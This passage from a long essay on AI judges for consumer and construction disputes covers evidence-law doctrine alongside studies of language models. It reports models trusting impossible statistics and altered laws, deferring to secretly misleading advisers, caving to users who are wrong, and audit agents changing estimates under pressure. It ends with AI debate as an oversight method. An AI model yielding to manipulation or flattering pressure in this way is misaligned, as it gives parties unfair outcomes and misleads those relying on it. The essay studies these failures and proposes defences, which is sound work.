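| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that the checklist produced blanket scepticism, because the models that came to trust impossible statistics much less also trusted valid ones less. That conclusion is a little too harsh for the top three models in the table, whose trust in impossible statistics fell more than their trust in valid ones. But an honest party would still lose some of the benefit of sound evidence, and the checklist made the other three models more trusting or changed them little. Pradhan and Goley also consider the checklist unrealistically helpful,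 because its writer had to know which flaws to expect.

In some versions, sources disclosed a possible conflict of interest. Disclosure did not make the models more cautious, and the analyst's pull rose by 0.018 on average. However, the disclosures were indirect. The retention analyst mentioned using the "same model I built when I sourced them", which only hints at a stake in the deal. In one disclosure, the disease analyst said the forecasting model had predicted an earlier surge, which sounds more like a credential. Models might respond differently to a plain statement that a source stands to gain.

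### Checking the interval with code

An operator can have software check a statistic before the judge compares it with anything else. The retention analyst reported that 75 percent of 2,400 customers had stayed, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 74.97 to 75.03 percent. Such an interval allows for the chance that a sample differs from the customers as a whole. Its usual width depends on the standard error, a measure of how much the result would vary between samples:

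standard error = √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 2,400) ≈ 0.0088

expected width = 2 × 1.96 × 0.0088 ≈ 0.035

The interval should therefore span about 3.5 percentage points. The reported span of 0.06 points is nearly 60 times too narrow, and would take a sample of about 8 million customers. The check could work as follows:

1. A model reads the analyst's claim alone and copies out the percentage, the sample size, the interval and the confidence level. The party confirms them.
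2. Ordinary code calculates the expected width.
3. If the reported interval is less than half as wide as expected, the system asks the party for an explanation and the underlying data.
4. The judge receives the analyst's estimate only after the party has resolved the discrepancy.

The check should flag only intervals that are too narrow. The valid version in the experiment ran from 72 to 78 percent, which is wider than this formula gives. That can happen when an analyst adjusts for comparing several groups of customers. A narrow interval can also have an innocent explanation, so the system should ask before rejecting anything. Someone may have mistyped the interval, or the 2,400 may have been nearly all the company's customers, which would leave almost no sampling error.

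Asking a model to look for problems is a poor substitute for doing the calculation in code. When the six models reviewed claims alone, they criticised every valid claim too, so a system that treated any criticism as a failure would reject all statistical evidence. Code applies the same published limit to both parties and gives the same answer every time.

Passing the estimate to the judge with a warning is simpler than withholding it but may not be enough, because Sonnet often trusted the analyst even after raising the problem itself. Deleting only the interval may not be enough either, because Opus named the analyst as the most credible source 97 percent of the time when the message described a sound method and gave no statistics. Withholding the estimate avoids both problems but delays the case. Pradhan and Goley did not test a separate check, so an operator should try it on files with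 planted errors and on sound ones.

Code can detect figures that contradict one another, but figures that agree may still be false. A party who invents the 75 percent can easily calculate a plausible interval to go with it, so passing the check should add little to the judge's confidence. Rule 702's requirement of sufficient data suggests a stronger test, which is to obtain the list of customers with the dates they left and recalculate retention from it. The system then has to establish that the list is genuine, and the other side has to be able to inspect it.

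Other statistics are harder to check. For the advertising claim, the system would have to ask which test the analyst used. For the disease claim, it would need to know how reliable both measures are, because random error limits how closely they can agree:

highest expected correlation = √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

For example, with reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, the limit is about 0.75. Code can do the calculation, but someone who knows the field has to supply or approve the reliabilities. A large construction claim may justify paying an expert to do that.

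### When the false authority is a law

Official-looking legal text can also mislead models. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how pairs of European Union laws affect each other, for instance whether one repeals the other. They gave the models the legal texts, and also versions in which they had changed details such as dates, exceptions or which law takes priority. The instructions allowed the models to disregard misleading material.

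The models had trouble telling useful citations from misleading ones, and tended to trust false but authoritative text over what they had learned in training. On medical questions, though, verified sources reliably helped. Larger models were more prone to defer to false authority, and Molfetta and colleagues connect this with larger models being better at following instructions. So an operator can't assume that a bigger model will solve the problem.

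Software can look up each quoted provision in the official source, compare the wording and confirm that the provision was in force on the relevant date. The AI judge's memory would be a poor substitute, since a law may have changed after the model was trained. The AI Arbitrator's rules, for example, limit the decision to what the parties submit. Unless those rules allow such a check, an altered quotation may go unnoticed if the other side misses it.

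### Why an AI judge needs a separate check

Courts test expert claims separately because jurors may lack the expertise to recognize a bad method. The practice also makes sense for AI judges, but for a different reason. An AI judge may have the expertise but fail to use it when it evaluates the claim alongside others.

The checker therefore doesn't need to know more than the judge. Where no formula exists to test a claim, the same model can first examine the claim by itself, as long as the operator has measured how often the model wrongly rejects sound claims. A model that scores well on a statistics exam may still need the check, because the exam presents each problem by itself. An auditor should run the judge on a realistic file full of conflicting statements, once with an impossible statistic, once with a valid one, and once with none. If the decision favours the party who submitted the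 statistic more when the statistic is impossible than when there is none, the judge needs the separate check.

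## Discounting a claim for the speaker's interest in the outcome

When a buyer seeking a $400 refund says they never dropped the camera, no formula can check the statement, so the AI judge has to decide how far to believe the buyer. Common-law courts once barred people with a stake in the outcome from testifying. They now let almost everyone testify and rely on the fact-finder to allow for the witness's interest.

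### When parties could not testify

According to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Ferguson v. Georgia* (1961), by the end of the sixteenth century English courts had barred the parties to civil cases from testifying. In the seventeenth century, they extended the bar to anyone else who stood to gain or lose from the result. Under older forms of trial, a party's oath could itself decide the case. Once juries began deciding cases on the evidence of witnesses, it seemed natural that a party could not be a witness.

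Abraham and White's *The Transformation of the Civil Trial* quotes the eighteenth-century scholar Jeffrey Gilbert's reasons for barring interested people from testifying. Gilbert argued that the bar kept them from "sliding into Perjury" and that their testimony could never produce rational belief. The first reason concerns protecting the witness's soul and the standing of the oath, neither of which is at stake when an AI judge reads unsworn messages. The second is a claim about evidence, and it could apply to an AI judge if it were true.

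The rule barring interested witnesses was hard to apply because courts had to define an interest, and they mostly limited it to money. If someone drove into a cart and damaged it, the cart's driver could not testify for its owner unless the owner first released the driver from liability. Yet a witness who felt honour-bound to help one side could testify, and the jury decided how much to believe them. Simon Greenleaf's 1842 American treatise covers the rule and its exceptions in 104 pages. An operator who excluded statements from interested parties would likewise have to decide whether to exclude those of a buyer's sister, or of a repair shop that hopes for more work from the seller.

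The bar also kept out people who knew what had happened. Abraham and White argue that many accident victims never sued because their own account was the only evidence they had. In many states a railway's employees could testify for the company once it had released them from liability, so a jury might hear from the employees but not from the victim. Few records of these trials survive, so Abraham and White infer such effects mainly from the rules. A shopping platform that ignored the parties' own accounts would probably favour sellers similarly, since professional merchants keep better records.

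In *Rationale of judicial evidence, specially applied to English practice* (1827), Bentham, the most famous critic of the rule barring interested witnesses from testifying, argued that courts should exclude evidence only when the delay and expense of obtaining it were likely to outweigh its value. He thought that cross-examination would deal with much of the perjury people feared, and that jurors who knew about a witness's interest could allow for it. An AI judge that works from documents cannot cross-examine witnesses, so Bentham's argument applies to it only if it actually allows for interest.

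England began letting interested witnesses who were not parties testify in 1843, and the parties to most civil cases in 1851. Connecticut was the first American state to let parties testify, under a law of 1848, and most others followed within three decades. Criminal defendants generally waited longer. Georgia still did not let them testify under oath in 1961, when the Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the trial judge had stopped the defendant's lawyer from questioning him. Georgia had let most other witnesses testify despite their interest since 1866. Under the preamble to that law, those who decide the facts should "exercise their judgment on the credit of the witnesses", so interest became a question of how much weight to give the testimony.

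The same Georgia law kept an exception, known as a dead man's statute, and some American states still have one. Suppose a contractor says that a building's owner, who has since died, agreed by phone to pay an extra $40,000. A typical dead man's statute would stop the contractor from testifying about the call in a claim against the owner's estate, because the owner can't contradict the story. The rule blocks invented conversations but also defeats an honest contractor who relied on a spoken promise. Some states instead let the survivor testify but require corroboration, or admit the dead person's own statements.

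An AI judge can follow these gentler versions when one side of a conversation cannot answer, for instance because the employee who took the call has left the company. It can ask for a phone record or a follow-up email, and for anything the absent person wrote about the call at the time.

### How much an interested statement proves

Take the buyer's statement that they never dropped the camera. Suppose that a share *h* of buyers answer such questions honestly. An honest buyer makes the statement with probability *a* if it is true and *e* if it is false, perhaps because a child dropped the camera and told nobody. A dishonest buyer always makes it. The likelihood ratio is then

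(ha + 1 − h) ÷ (he + 1 − h)

With *a* = 0.95 and *e* = 0.05, the results are as follows. The last column starts from even odds.

| Share of honest speakers (h) | Likelihood ratio | Probability after the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 95% |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 65% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |

When one buyer in ten is dishonest, the ratio falls from 19 to 6.6, because that tenth makes most of the false statements. Among 1,000 buyers whose cameras had in fact been dropped, 45 honest ones would make the false statement by mistake and 100 dishonest ones would make it deliberately.

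The ratio never falls below 1, however many liars there are, as long as honest people make the statement more often when it is true. The speaker's interest weakens a claim as evidence, sometimes until it is worth almost nothing, but does not by itself make it evidence of the opposite. A judge who thinks "the buyer would say that, so the camera was probably dropped" has made a mistake, because buyers with undropped cameras would say it too. The formula assumes that liars are equally common whether the statement is true or false. If the buyer's wording matches a script that circulates among refund fraudsters, the ratio could fall below 1, but because of the script rather than the buyer's interest.

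The seller has an interest too. If the seller says the camera shows signs of a fall, and sellers are as honest and accurate as buyers, the two statements cancel out and the judge has to decide the case on the other evidence. An AI judge that discounts only the buyer's word has in effect decided in advance to believe the seller.

The judge should not apply the formula to the refund demand itself. Every buyer in these disputes says the camera arrived broken, so if the judge starts from the share of such disputes in which buyers are right, that figure already accounts for the complaint. Similarly, if a photo's likelihood ratio is based on how often false claimants supply one, it already accounts for their dishonesty, and a further discount for interest would count it twice.

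A platform may be able to measure the ratio without knowing how many people are honest. Suppose technicians inspect cameras returned by 400 buyers and find that 200 had been dropped. If 195 buyers with undropped cameras and 105 buyers with dropped ones had said they never dropped theirs, the ratio is 195 ÷ 105, or about 1.9. The result would hold only for similar disputes, because more people may lie when more money is at stake or when they don't expect an inspection.

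### Admissions and other statements against interest

An interested party's file may contain statements that the party had no reason to invent. American courts have rules for identifying such statements, mostly to admit those that the hearsay rule would otherwise exclude. An AI judge that reads the whole file can use the same rules to help decide how much weight to give each statement.

Suppose the seller wrote to the buyer, "Sorry, I think the lens was already loose when I packed it." If sellers write something like this 30 percent of the time when it is true and 1 percent of the time when it is false, the likelihood ratio is

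0.30 ÷ 0.01 = 30

If the buyer's claim was as likely to be true as false beforehand, the seller's admission makes it about 97 percent likely to be true. This is because hardly anyone writes such a message about a sound camera, even though most sellers with a faulty one don't write it either. The absence of an admission is 0.70 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.7, times as likely with a faulty camera as with a sound one, so it counts slightly in the seller's favour.

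Two federal rules could let a court hear about such a message, for different reasons. Rule 804(b)(3), which is based on reliability, covers a statement against interest by someone who cannot testify. The statement must be so damaging to the speaker's money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. In a criminal case, the rule can also require other supporting evidence.

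Rule 801(d)(2) covers an opposing party's own statement, and it does not require the statement to be reliable or even to have been damaging when the party made it. A party has little ground to object that it could not cross-examine itself, and it can explain in court what it meant. Suppose a contractor wrote to its bank in March that a building was on schedule, and now claims that the owner had been delaying the work since February. The owner can use the letter against the contractor. But the contractor wanted a loan, so it had a reason to say the building was on schedule even if it wasn't. An AI judge would give this letter far too much weight if it treated every statement by an opposing party as a confession.

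Even a real admission may be accompanied by self-serving claims. In Williamson v. United States (1994), police caught a man with cocaine in his car, and he admitted to carrying it but said it belonged to someone else. The Supreme Court held that Rule 804(b)(3) covers only the remarks that incriminate the speaker, because people often mix truth with attempts to shift the blame. Similarly, if a seller admits that the box was scuffed but insists that the camera inside was perfect, only the statement about the box deserves extra belief.

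Parties change their behaviour once they know that an AI judge searches their messages for admissions. If sellers adopt a scripted reply that never concedes a fault, and only 2 percent of those with faulty cameras still admit it, the ratio of true to false admission rates falls from 30 to 2. Buyers can also make admissions less reliable by asking leading questions until a polite seller agrees that something might have gone wrong. If this raises the rate of false admissions from 1 to 5 percent, the ratio falls from 30 to 6. The judge therefore needs the whole conversation, including the question that led to the admission.

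A speaker who appears to make a sacrifice may also have nothing to lose. A bankrupt subcontractor can take the blame for a collapsed wall to protect the main contractor, knowing nobody will collect any money from it. The judge has to ask what the speaker stood to lose when making the claim.

### Statements made before the motive arose

When one side accuses a witness of inventing a story, the other side may want to show that the witness told the same story earlier. The Supreme Court limited this in Tome v. United States (1995), in which a father was on trial for sexually abusing his young daughter. The defence argued that she had made up the accusation to live with her mother. Prosecutors called six witnesses who repeated things she had said about the abuse, but she had made those statements after the alleged motive arose. The Court held that, under the federal rule, an earlier statement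 can rebut a charge of fabrication only if the witness made it before the motive arose.

The timing matters because a liar can repeat a claim as easily as an honest person can. Under the formula above, a buyer who says ten times that they never dropped the camera provides little more evidence than one who says it once.

The four dissenting justices objected that a later statement can still be convincing, for example if the speaker had an even stronger reason to tell the truth at the time. The majority's fixed rule is easier for trial judges to apply when they decide what a jury may hear. The dissent's approach suits an AI judge better, because the AI has to weigh the statement anyway and can consider how strong each motive was.

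The judge must also identify the right motive. Suppose the seller claims the buyer dropped the camera on Saturday and then blamed the seller. A complaint the buyer sent on Thursday is good evidence against that claim, since the buyer would have had no damage to hide yet, but it doesn't rebut a claim that the buyer planned the fraud before ordering.

Buyers who know the rule can complain about every purchase on the day it arrives, in case they need the complaint later. An early complaint is therefore stronger evidence if the same buyer has accepted many other deliveries without complaining. Sellers can similarly add "tested and working" to every listing. Someone may backdate a document, so the platform should rely on the time its own system recorded, not the date typed on the page.

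### Routine records and records made for a lawsuit

Businesses write down many things before they have any dispute in mind. Federal Rule of Evidence 803(6) admits a record made near the time of the event, from the knowledge of someone who was there, as a regular practice of the business. The opponent can still have it excluded by showing that its source or preparation makes it untrustworthy. The usual argument for admitting such records is that the business needs them to be right, since a company with a false payroll would pay the wrong people.

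Palmer v. Hoffman (1943) shows the limit of that argument. Two days after a train hit a car at a crossing, the train's engineer described the accident in an interview. He died before the trial, and the railway offered his account as a business record. The Supreme Court refused to treat it as one, because the railway's business was running trains and the account was mainly useful for fighting lawsuits. The justices also foresaw that companies could exploit a looser rule by setting up a regular system for recording their own version of every accident.

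A construction foreman uses a diary to plan the next day's deliveries, so mistakes in it cost the contractor money. A "delay log" that the contractor began after a lawyer's letter isn't used to plan work. A contractor who expects an AI judge to trust diaries can add a line blaming the owner to each day's entry. That line then appears in a routine record, but the contractor loses nothing if it is false.

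An AI judge can look for signs that the contractor's interest shaped its site diary by asking who relied on each part of the diary and whether it ever mentions the contractor's own mistakes. If a year of entries blames the owner for every delay, those entries should get little more weight than the contractor's statement of claim. The diary's figure for the number of workers on site is better evidence if the contractor used the same figure to pay wages.

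### Whether AI models allow for motive

Language models can discount a claim for the speaker's interest in the outcome when the motive is plain. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) first tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a guessing game with another player. The models moved their guesses further towards the other player's answer when the models had seen it secretly than when the player had offered it as advice. They also relied more on the other player when the two would share a reward than when they were competing.

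A second experiment measured the size of the discount. Someone recommended a financial, medical or property-related option, and the researchers varied both how close the speaker was to the listener and what the speaker would earn. They compared the models with a mathematical account of a rational listener, which treats the speaker as pursuing a mixture of two aims:

speaker's aim = λ × listener's benefit + (1 − λ) × speaker's benefit

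Here λ (lambda) ranges from 0, for a speaker who cares only about their own reward, to 1, for a selfless speaker. The rational listener infers what would have made the speaker's statement worth making. Unlike the formula with *h*, this model allows for partly honest speakers.

The researchers asked each model how much it trusted the speaker and how attractive it thought the speaker's reward was. They calculated how strongly a rational listener with those views would believe the recommendation, and checked whether the model's own belief rose and fell with that result. For four leading models of the time, the correlation averaged between 0.79 and 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. Models trained to reason at length did worse. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini scored about 0.7 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.33.

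The match with the rational listener almost disappeared with real advertisements. Wu and colleagues took the transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names and asked three of the models to rate the products. The correlations ranged from −0.01 to 0.19. In most comparisons, the models came closer to the rational listener on the shortest quarter of the transcripts than on the longest quarter, which suggests that the extra material in longer transcripts distracted them.

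Part of the drop may come from the test's design. Every channel had a sponsor, so the speakers' incentives may have varied less than in the invented cases, and that alone would lower a correlation. A transcript can also contain real information about a product, which the mathematical account ignores. The test also measures whether a model's beliefs are consistent with each other, not whether its product ratings were right. But a dispute file is more like the transcripts than the short invented cases, because it is long and the parties seldom say what they stand to gain from each sentence.

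Newer models also react strongly to an openly stated motive. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) tested whether AI agents doing audit work would change an estimate under pressure. They changed it 194 times out of 1,484 when the request included a neutral sentence, and 52 times when it included a hint of a career reward. The agents seem to have taken the offer as a sign that something was wrong. The reward was for the agent, not the person making the request, so the result bears only indirectly on interested testimony. It contrasts with Pradhan and Goley's finding that indirect disclosures of a conflict of interest did not make models more cautious.

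A claim is harder to discount when the speaker's motive is hidden. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, tasks such as choosing the best of four real online listings when one was a real scam. Another model, which knew the right answer, sent advice. When the adviser had secret instructions to mislead, the models' success rate fell by an average of 41 percentage points, from about 70 percent. Honest advice raised it by 20 points.

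The models could recognise bad advice when asked. On a scale from −1 (against the goal) to 1 (ideal), they rated the actions that misleading advisers recommended at −0.47 on average, and those that honest advisers recommended at 0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models were able to judge the advice but trusted the adviser too readily. The study used only 24 tasks, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The models also had less information than an AI judge does, since a judge can always see that a party wants to win.

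A model may also start with too kind a view of people. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compared the motives that humans and five models reported in the same scenario. An AI judge with this bias would set *h* too high.

### Warnings, separate steps and checkable conditions

The simplest remedy is to remind the model of the speaker's motive. Wu and colleagues added a sentence telling the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives in recommending the product. Correlations with the rational listener rose in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, but the highest was only 0.31. More general warnings about bias helped less.

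Robinson and colleagues told their models that the advice might be helpful or manipulative and that they should follow it only if they believed it was correct. They compared this warning with a procedure that splits the work:

1. One query extracts the action the adviser recommends.
2. Another rates that action without seeing the adviser's words.
3. A third chooses an action as if there were no adviser.
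4. A formula raises or lowers its trust in the adviser according to the rating, then picks between the two actions.

| Change in success rate | Misleading adviser | Honest adviser |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy, compared with no adviser | −41 points | +20 points |
| Warning, compared with no remedy | +18 points | −16 points |
| Separate queries, compared with no remedy | +36 points | −17 points |

The separate queries worked much better against misleading advice and about as well when the advice was good, because the models mostly ignored the adviser. They scored about 4 points below their unadvised score when the adviser was misleading and about 3 points above it when the adviser was honest. Under the formula, a model follows the adviser only when its trust in the adviser exceeds its own success rate. If trust starts at 0.5 and the model succeeds 70 percent of the time alone, it follows a single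 piece of advice only when the rating is about 0.9 or more.

A shopper who can read the listings can reasonably ignore an adviser. An AI judge often can't ignore the parties, because only they know what happened when the box was opened. But it can still assess the photos, the records and the timing before it reads either party's argument, and then consider how much each party's word should change that assessment.

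A warning may simply make a model stubborn. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, tested for this by having simulated users challenge seven models' answers, both when the models were wrong and when they were right. They measured how well a model tells the two apart with

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is how often the model gives way to a user who is right, F is how often it gives way to one who is wrong, and z converts each percentage to a position on the normal curve. A model that gives way 84 percent of the time to the right user and 50 percent to the wrong one has a d′ of about 1. So does a model with rates of 50 and 16 percent. The second model resists more but is no better at recognising who is right.

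OpenAI's two GPT-6 models were best at telling right users from wrong ones, scoring between 1.5 and 1.8, and gave way to a wrong user at most a quarter of the time. Llama 3.3 70B gave way to everyone at least 96 percent of the time. Stronger wording added little pressure. Naming a textbook the model could not consult made five of the seven models more likely to give way, and four became worse at telling right users from wrong ones. These users had no stated stake in the questions, so the experiment concerns pressure more than motive, but an interested party can also cite a source the model cannot check.

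Basta and colleagues then told three of the models to change an answer only for an argument or fact that survived re-examination. When users claimed authority, Llama gave in to wrong users 11 percent of the time, down from 97, but it also accepted corrections from right users only 38 percent of the time, down from 99. GPT-6 Luna yielded less often to both groups but got no better at telling them apart.

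A condition that the system could check worked far better. In another test, the models acted as customer-support agents who were allowed to change an account's email address only after the system confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven, including Llama, never made the change without that confirmation, and they acted on at least 98 percent of verified requests. An operator should therefore have the judge rely on records instead of a party's word wherever possible. For example, the courier's scan can establish when the box arrived, so the judge need not decide whether the buyer is honest about the date.

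When no record can settle a statement, the operator can have a separate model note who made it, when, and what the speaker stood to gain then. The judge then reads a plain description of the speaker's interest next to the statement, instead of searching a long file for it. The experiments support stating motives plainly and separating the steps, but they did not test this arrangement on disputes, so the operator has to test it.

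A good test gives the judge several versions of the same file. In the first, nobody says whether the box arrived crushed. In the second, a courier with no stake says it did, and in the third, the buyer says so in the same words. Suppose that 99 percent of couriers and half of buyers are honest, with the error rates used earlier. If the probability that the box arrived crushed starts at 50 percent, the courier's statement should raise it to about 94 percent and the buyer's to about 65 percent. If both statements raise it to 94 percent, the judge is ignoring interest, and if the buyer's statement lowers it below 50 percent, the judge is treating interest as proof of a lie. Running the test again with the seller as the speaker would show whether the judge discounts one side more than the other, which could be one cause of the lean towards buyers in VerdictBench.

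## Second-hand statements and questioning by the other side

Parties often repeat what somebody else told them. The buyer in the camera dispute might report that a neighbour watched the delivery and said the box looked fine. An AI judge that allows for the buyer's interest still has to decide how far to trust the neighbour, who may have seen the box only from an upstairs window. In an American court, the hearsay rule would normally exclude the remark.

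### The reasons for the hearsay rule

Any witness can go wrong in perception, memory or narration, according to the official notes in the United States Code's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013). The neighbour might have missed a dent on the far side of the box, remembered a different parcel, or meant only that the box was dry. Some lists of these errors also include insincerity. Courts try to limit them by having witnesses testify under oath, in front of the fact-finder and subject to cross-examination. The neighbour's words reach the court through the buyer, so the neighbour has not been sworn in, observed by the fact-finder or cross-examined.

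The hearsay rule applies only when a party offers a second-hand statement to prove that the statement is true. Suppose the seller refused a refund after the courier reported water damage. The courier's message can show why the seller refused, even if the courier was wrong. An AI judge has to distinguish these two uses, or it will treat the seller's reason for refusing as proof of water damage.

The committee that drafted the federal rules observed that nobody wanted to exclude all hearsay, since second-hand evidence is often better than none. It considered letting judges weigh each statement individually, but expected this to make rulings unpredictable and trials harder to prepare for. It therefore kept the traditional ban, with exceptions for statements that seem reliable, such as routine business records and statements against the speaker's interest. The committee's worries matter less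 for an AI judge that weighs everything in the file, because it doesn't have to decide whether to admit each item. Its designer still needs to know how much each missing safeguard would have helped.

The oath seems to matter least. A sworn statement made outside the trial is normally still hearsay, and a recent amendment reduces the oath's role further. Suppose a foreman testifies that a crane was working in March, but sent a text message that month complaining that it was broken. Federal juries could formerly use the text only as a reason to doubt the foreman's testimony. They could treat an earlier statement like this as proof that the crane was broken only if the foreman had made it under penalty of perjury in a formal proceeding. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) removed that condition, effective December 1. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Rules Changes Run the Gamut. Practitioners Must Take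 Note* explains that parties can now offer such statements as evidence of what happened. The foreman must still be in court to answer questions about the text, and a rules committee memo from U.S. Courts cites that opportunity for questioning to justify the change.

### What people learn from watching a witness

Courts have traditionally believed that a witness's demeanour, meaning their manner and expression, gives valuable clues to whether they are telling the truth. Psychologists have found that it gives very few. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo published a meta-analysis of experiments in which more than 24,000 people judged whether speakers were lying. The average accuracy was about 54 percent, when guessing would give 50. People correctly classified 61 percent of true statements and 47 percent of lies. When an observer calls a speaker a liar, the likelihood ratio in favour of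 a lie is therefore only

0.47 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 1.2

which raises a 50 percent suspicion to about 55 percent. Police officers and others with professional experience did no better than anyone else. People also did worse when they could see the speaker but not hear the words.

In a further set of meta-analyses in 2011, Maria Hartwig and Bond concluded that people's instincts about lying are fairly sound, but that liars and truthful people behave too similarly for those instincts to help much. Software that studies a witness's face would have the same shortage of clues. Many of these experiments used students with little to lose, so serious lies may look somewhat different, but that isn't a safe assumption.

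Presence may also discourage lying, because it is harder to lie about people to their faces. An AI judge that works from documents loses this deterrent, but it is hardly any worse at recognising lies, and it can't mistake a witness's nervousness for dishonesty.

### What cross-examination can expose

The evidence scholar Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". The notes in the United States Code more cautiously describe faith in its effectiveness as a "belief, or perhaps hope". Wigmore's praise is broad, and some functions of cross-examination are easier to defend than others.

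| Question to the neighbour | What the answer might expose |
|---|---|
| What did you mean by "fine"? | Ambiguity: the neighbour meant only that the box was dry |
| Where were you standing? | A gap in perception: only one side was visible |
| What happened after the courier left? | An omitted fact: the box fell off the step |
| Why did you tell the courier it was dented? | An inconsistency |

These questions would work in writing, and none depends on a confession. The answer to the second alone could remove most of the remark's value as evidence. Suppose an undamaged box looks fine to 95 percent of observers. If a damaged box looks fine to 20 percent of people who see all of it, the remark has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.20, or 4.75. If it looks fine to 80 percent of people who see only one side, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2.

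Cross-examination can also damage good testimony. Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne (2003) questioned five- and six-year-olds about an event they had taken part in, using the challenging, leading style of a courtroom lawyer. Many of the children changed their answers, including correct ones. Tim Valentine and Katie Maras (2011) found that this style of questioning made adults less accurate too. A well-prepared liar with a simple story may withstand questions that confuse an honest witness. The case for clarifying questions is therefore much stronger than for hostile ones, and an AI judge that questions the parties should begin with open questions.

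### Whether jurors overrate hearsay

Courts also exclude hearsay because they fear that jurors will believe it too readily. Mock-jury experiments give this fear only limited support. Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos (1991) varied the strength of the hearsay and of the other evidence in a case, and only the other evidence significantly affected verdicts. Peter Miene, Roger Park and Eugene Borgida (1992) found that mock jurors gave a second-hand account less weight than an eyewitness's. However, Jonathan Golding and colleagues (1997) found in experiments on child abuse cases that people believed an adult who repeated a child's account roughly as readily as they believed the child.

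These findings count against excluding hearsay on the assumption that people can't tell it from first-hand evidence. They don't establish that jurors give hearsay the right weight. Jurors may discount a second-hand account too little or too much, and because the cases were invented, there is no true answer to check the verdicts against.

How much an AI judge should discount a repeated statement depends on who repeats it. Suppose the neighbour's own message would have a likelihood ratio of 9, because the neighbour would send it 90 percent of the time if the box was sound and 10 percent of the time if it was not. The judge has only the buyer's account of it. If 80 percent of buyers repeat such messages faithfully and the rest claim the neighbour's support whatever the neighbour said, the ratio becomes

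(0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2) ≈ 3.3

The buyer's account of the message still supports the buyer's claim, so the judge should not ignore it. But a screenshot or forwarded copy would be worth nearly three times as much, and the buyer can probably supply one in a minute. The judge should ask for it before deciding how far to trust the account.

### A summary is also a second-hand statement

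An AI judge may create second-hand statements itself. In a long case, one model may summarise each exhibit, another combine the summaries into a timeline, and a third write the decision. The third model then has only the other models' accounts of an exhibit such as a bank record.

Small errors in relaying evidence matter most when the original evidence is strong. Suppose a bank record shows a payment 99 percent of the time when the payment happened and 1 percent of the time when it did not. The record is then 99 times as likely to show a payment if one happened. If a summariser misreads 2 percent of records and reports payment or non-payment at random in those cases, that ratio falls to about 50. With four such steps between the record and the decision, it falls to about 20. A judge that gives the final account the same weight as the bank record will be far too confident.

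Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, measured how summaries affect whole judgments. AI models played the judge, plaintiff and defendant in simulations of real Chinese civil cases. After the main stages, another model summarised the disputed issues, findings and figures for later use. The researchers changed only the model that wrote these summaries, and an AI evaluator scored the resulting judgments against the real ones.

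| Model writing the summaries | Average score |
|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.07 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.00 |

The judgments about who was liable and for how much became worse, though the judge was the same model throughout. The test used only 30 cases, so the exact differences are uncertain. An operator that carefully tests its judge but uses a cheap model for summaries could still miss a major source of error.

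One precaution is to check each summary against its source before the next model uses it. *CLAIR-Fin* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering system for financial reports that places such a check between the model that drafts a claim and the model that attacks it. If the cited evidence doesn't support the draft, the system allows one attempt at repair, and if that fails it marks the evidence as insufficient. The whole system scored 0.889 for faithfulness to the source, compared with 0.780 for a simple baseline. It had several other safeguards, so the gain can't all be attributed to the check.

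In American courts, Rule 1006 lets a party summarise material too bulky to examine conveniently in court, but the party must make the originals available to the other side. Since December 2024, such a summary has been admissible whether or not the originals are in evidence, according to the American Association for Justice's *Rule Changes Effective Dec. 1, 2024*. An AI judge can go further because opening an original takes it little effort. Every factual sentence in a summary should link to the page it came from, and the judge should read that page before relying on the sentence for anything that could change the result. A human arbitrator reviewing the draft needs the same links.

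Links from a summary to its source help the judge catch misreadings but not omissions. If the summary of a site diary leaves out the one entry that mentions a strike, the judge has no sentence to check. The parties are most likely to notice the omission because each knows which entries help it, so they should be able to point the judge to any page of an exhibit as well as correct the summary's wording.

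### Debate, consultancy and questions to a copy

Researchers have tested having AI systems argue against each other. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a training method in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. O'Keefe later compared this method with trials. Irving and his colleagues hoped that an honest debater could expose any lie by leading the judge to the one step where it fails, so that the judge would need to understand only that step.

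The usual comparison is consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer and the judge can question the adviser. Researchers typically assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. Some AI safety researchers consider this an unfairly weak comparison, because a model might never have chosen to defend that answer. But the setup is quite realistic for disputes between interested parties. A seller argues that the camera worked whether or not it did, so a judge who hears only the seller is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy.

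Debate did not work well at first. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues' *Writeup*, a 2020 account of research at OpenAI, describes debates between people on tricky physics questions, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble melts. The dishonest debater ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject. The researchers then made each round focus on one disputed claim, but the dishonest debater made ambiguous claims and, when the opponent attacked one meaning of a claim, said the claim had meant something else.

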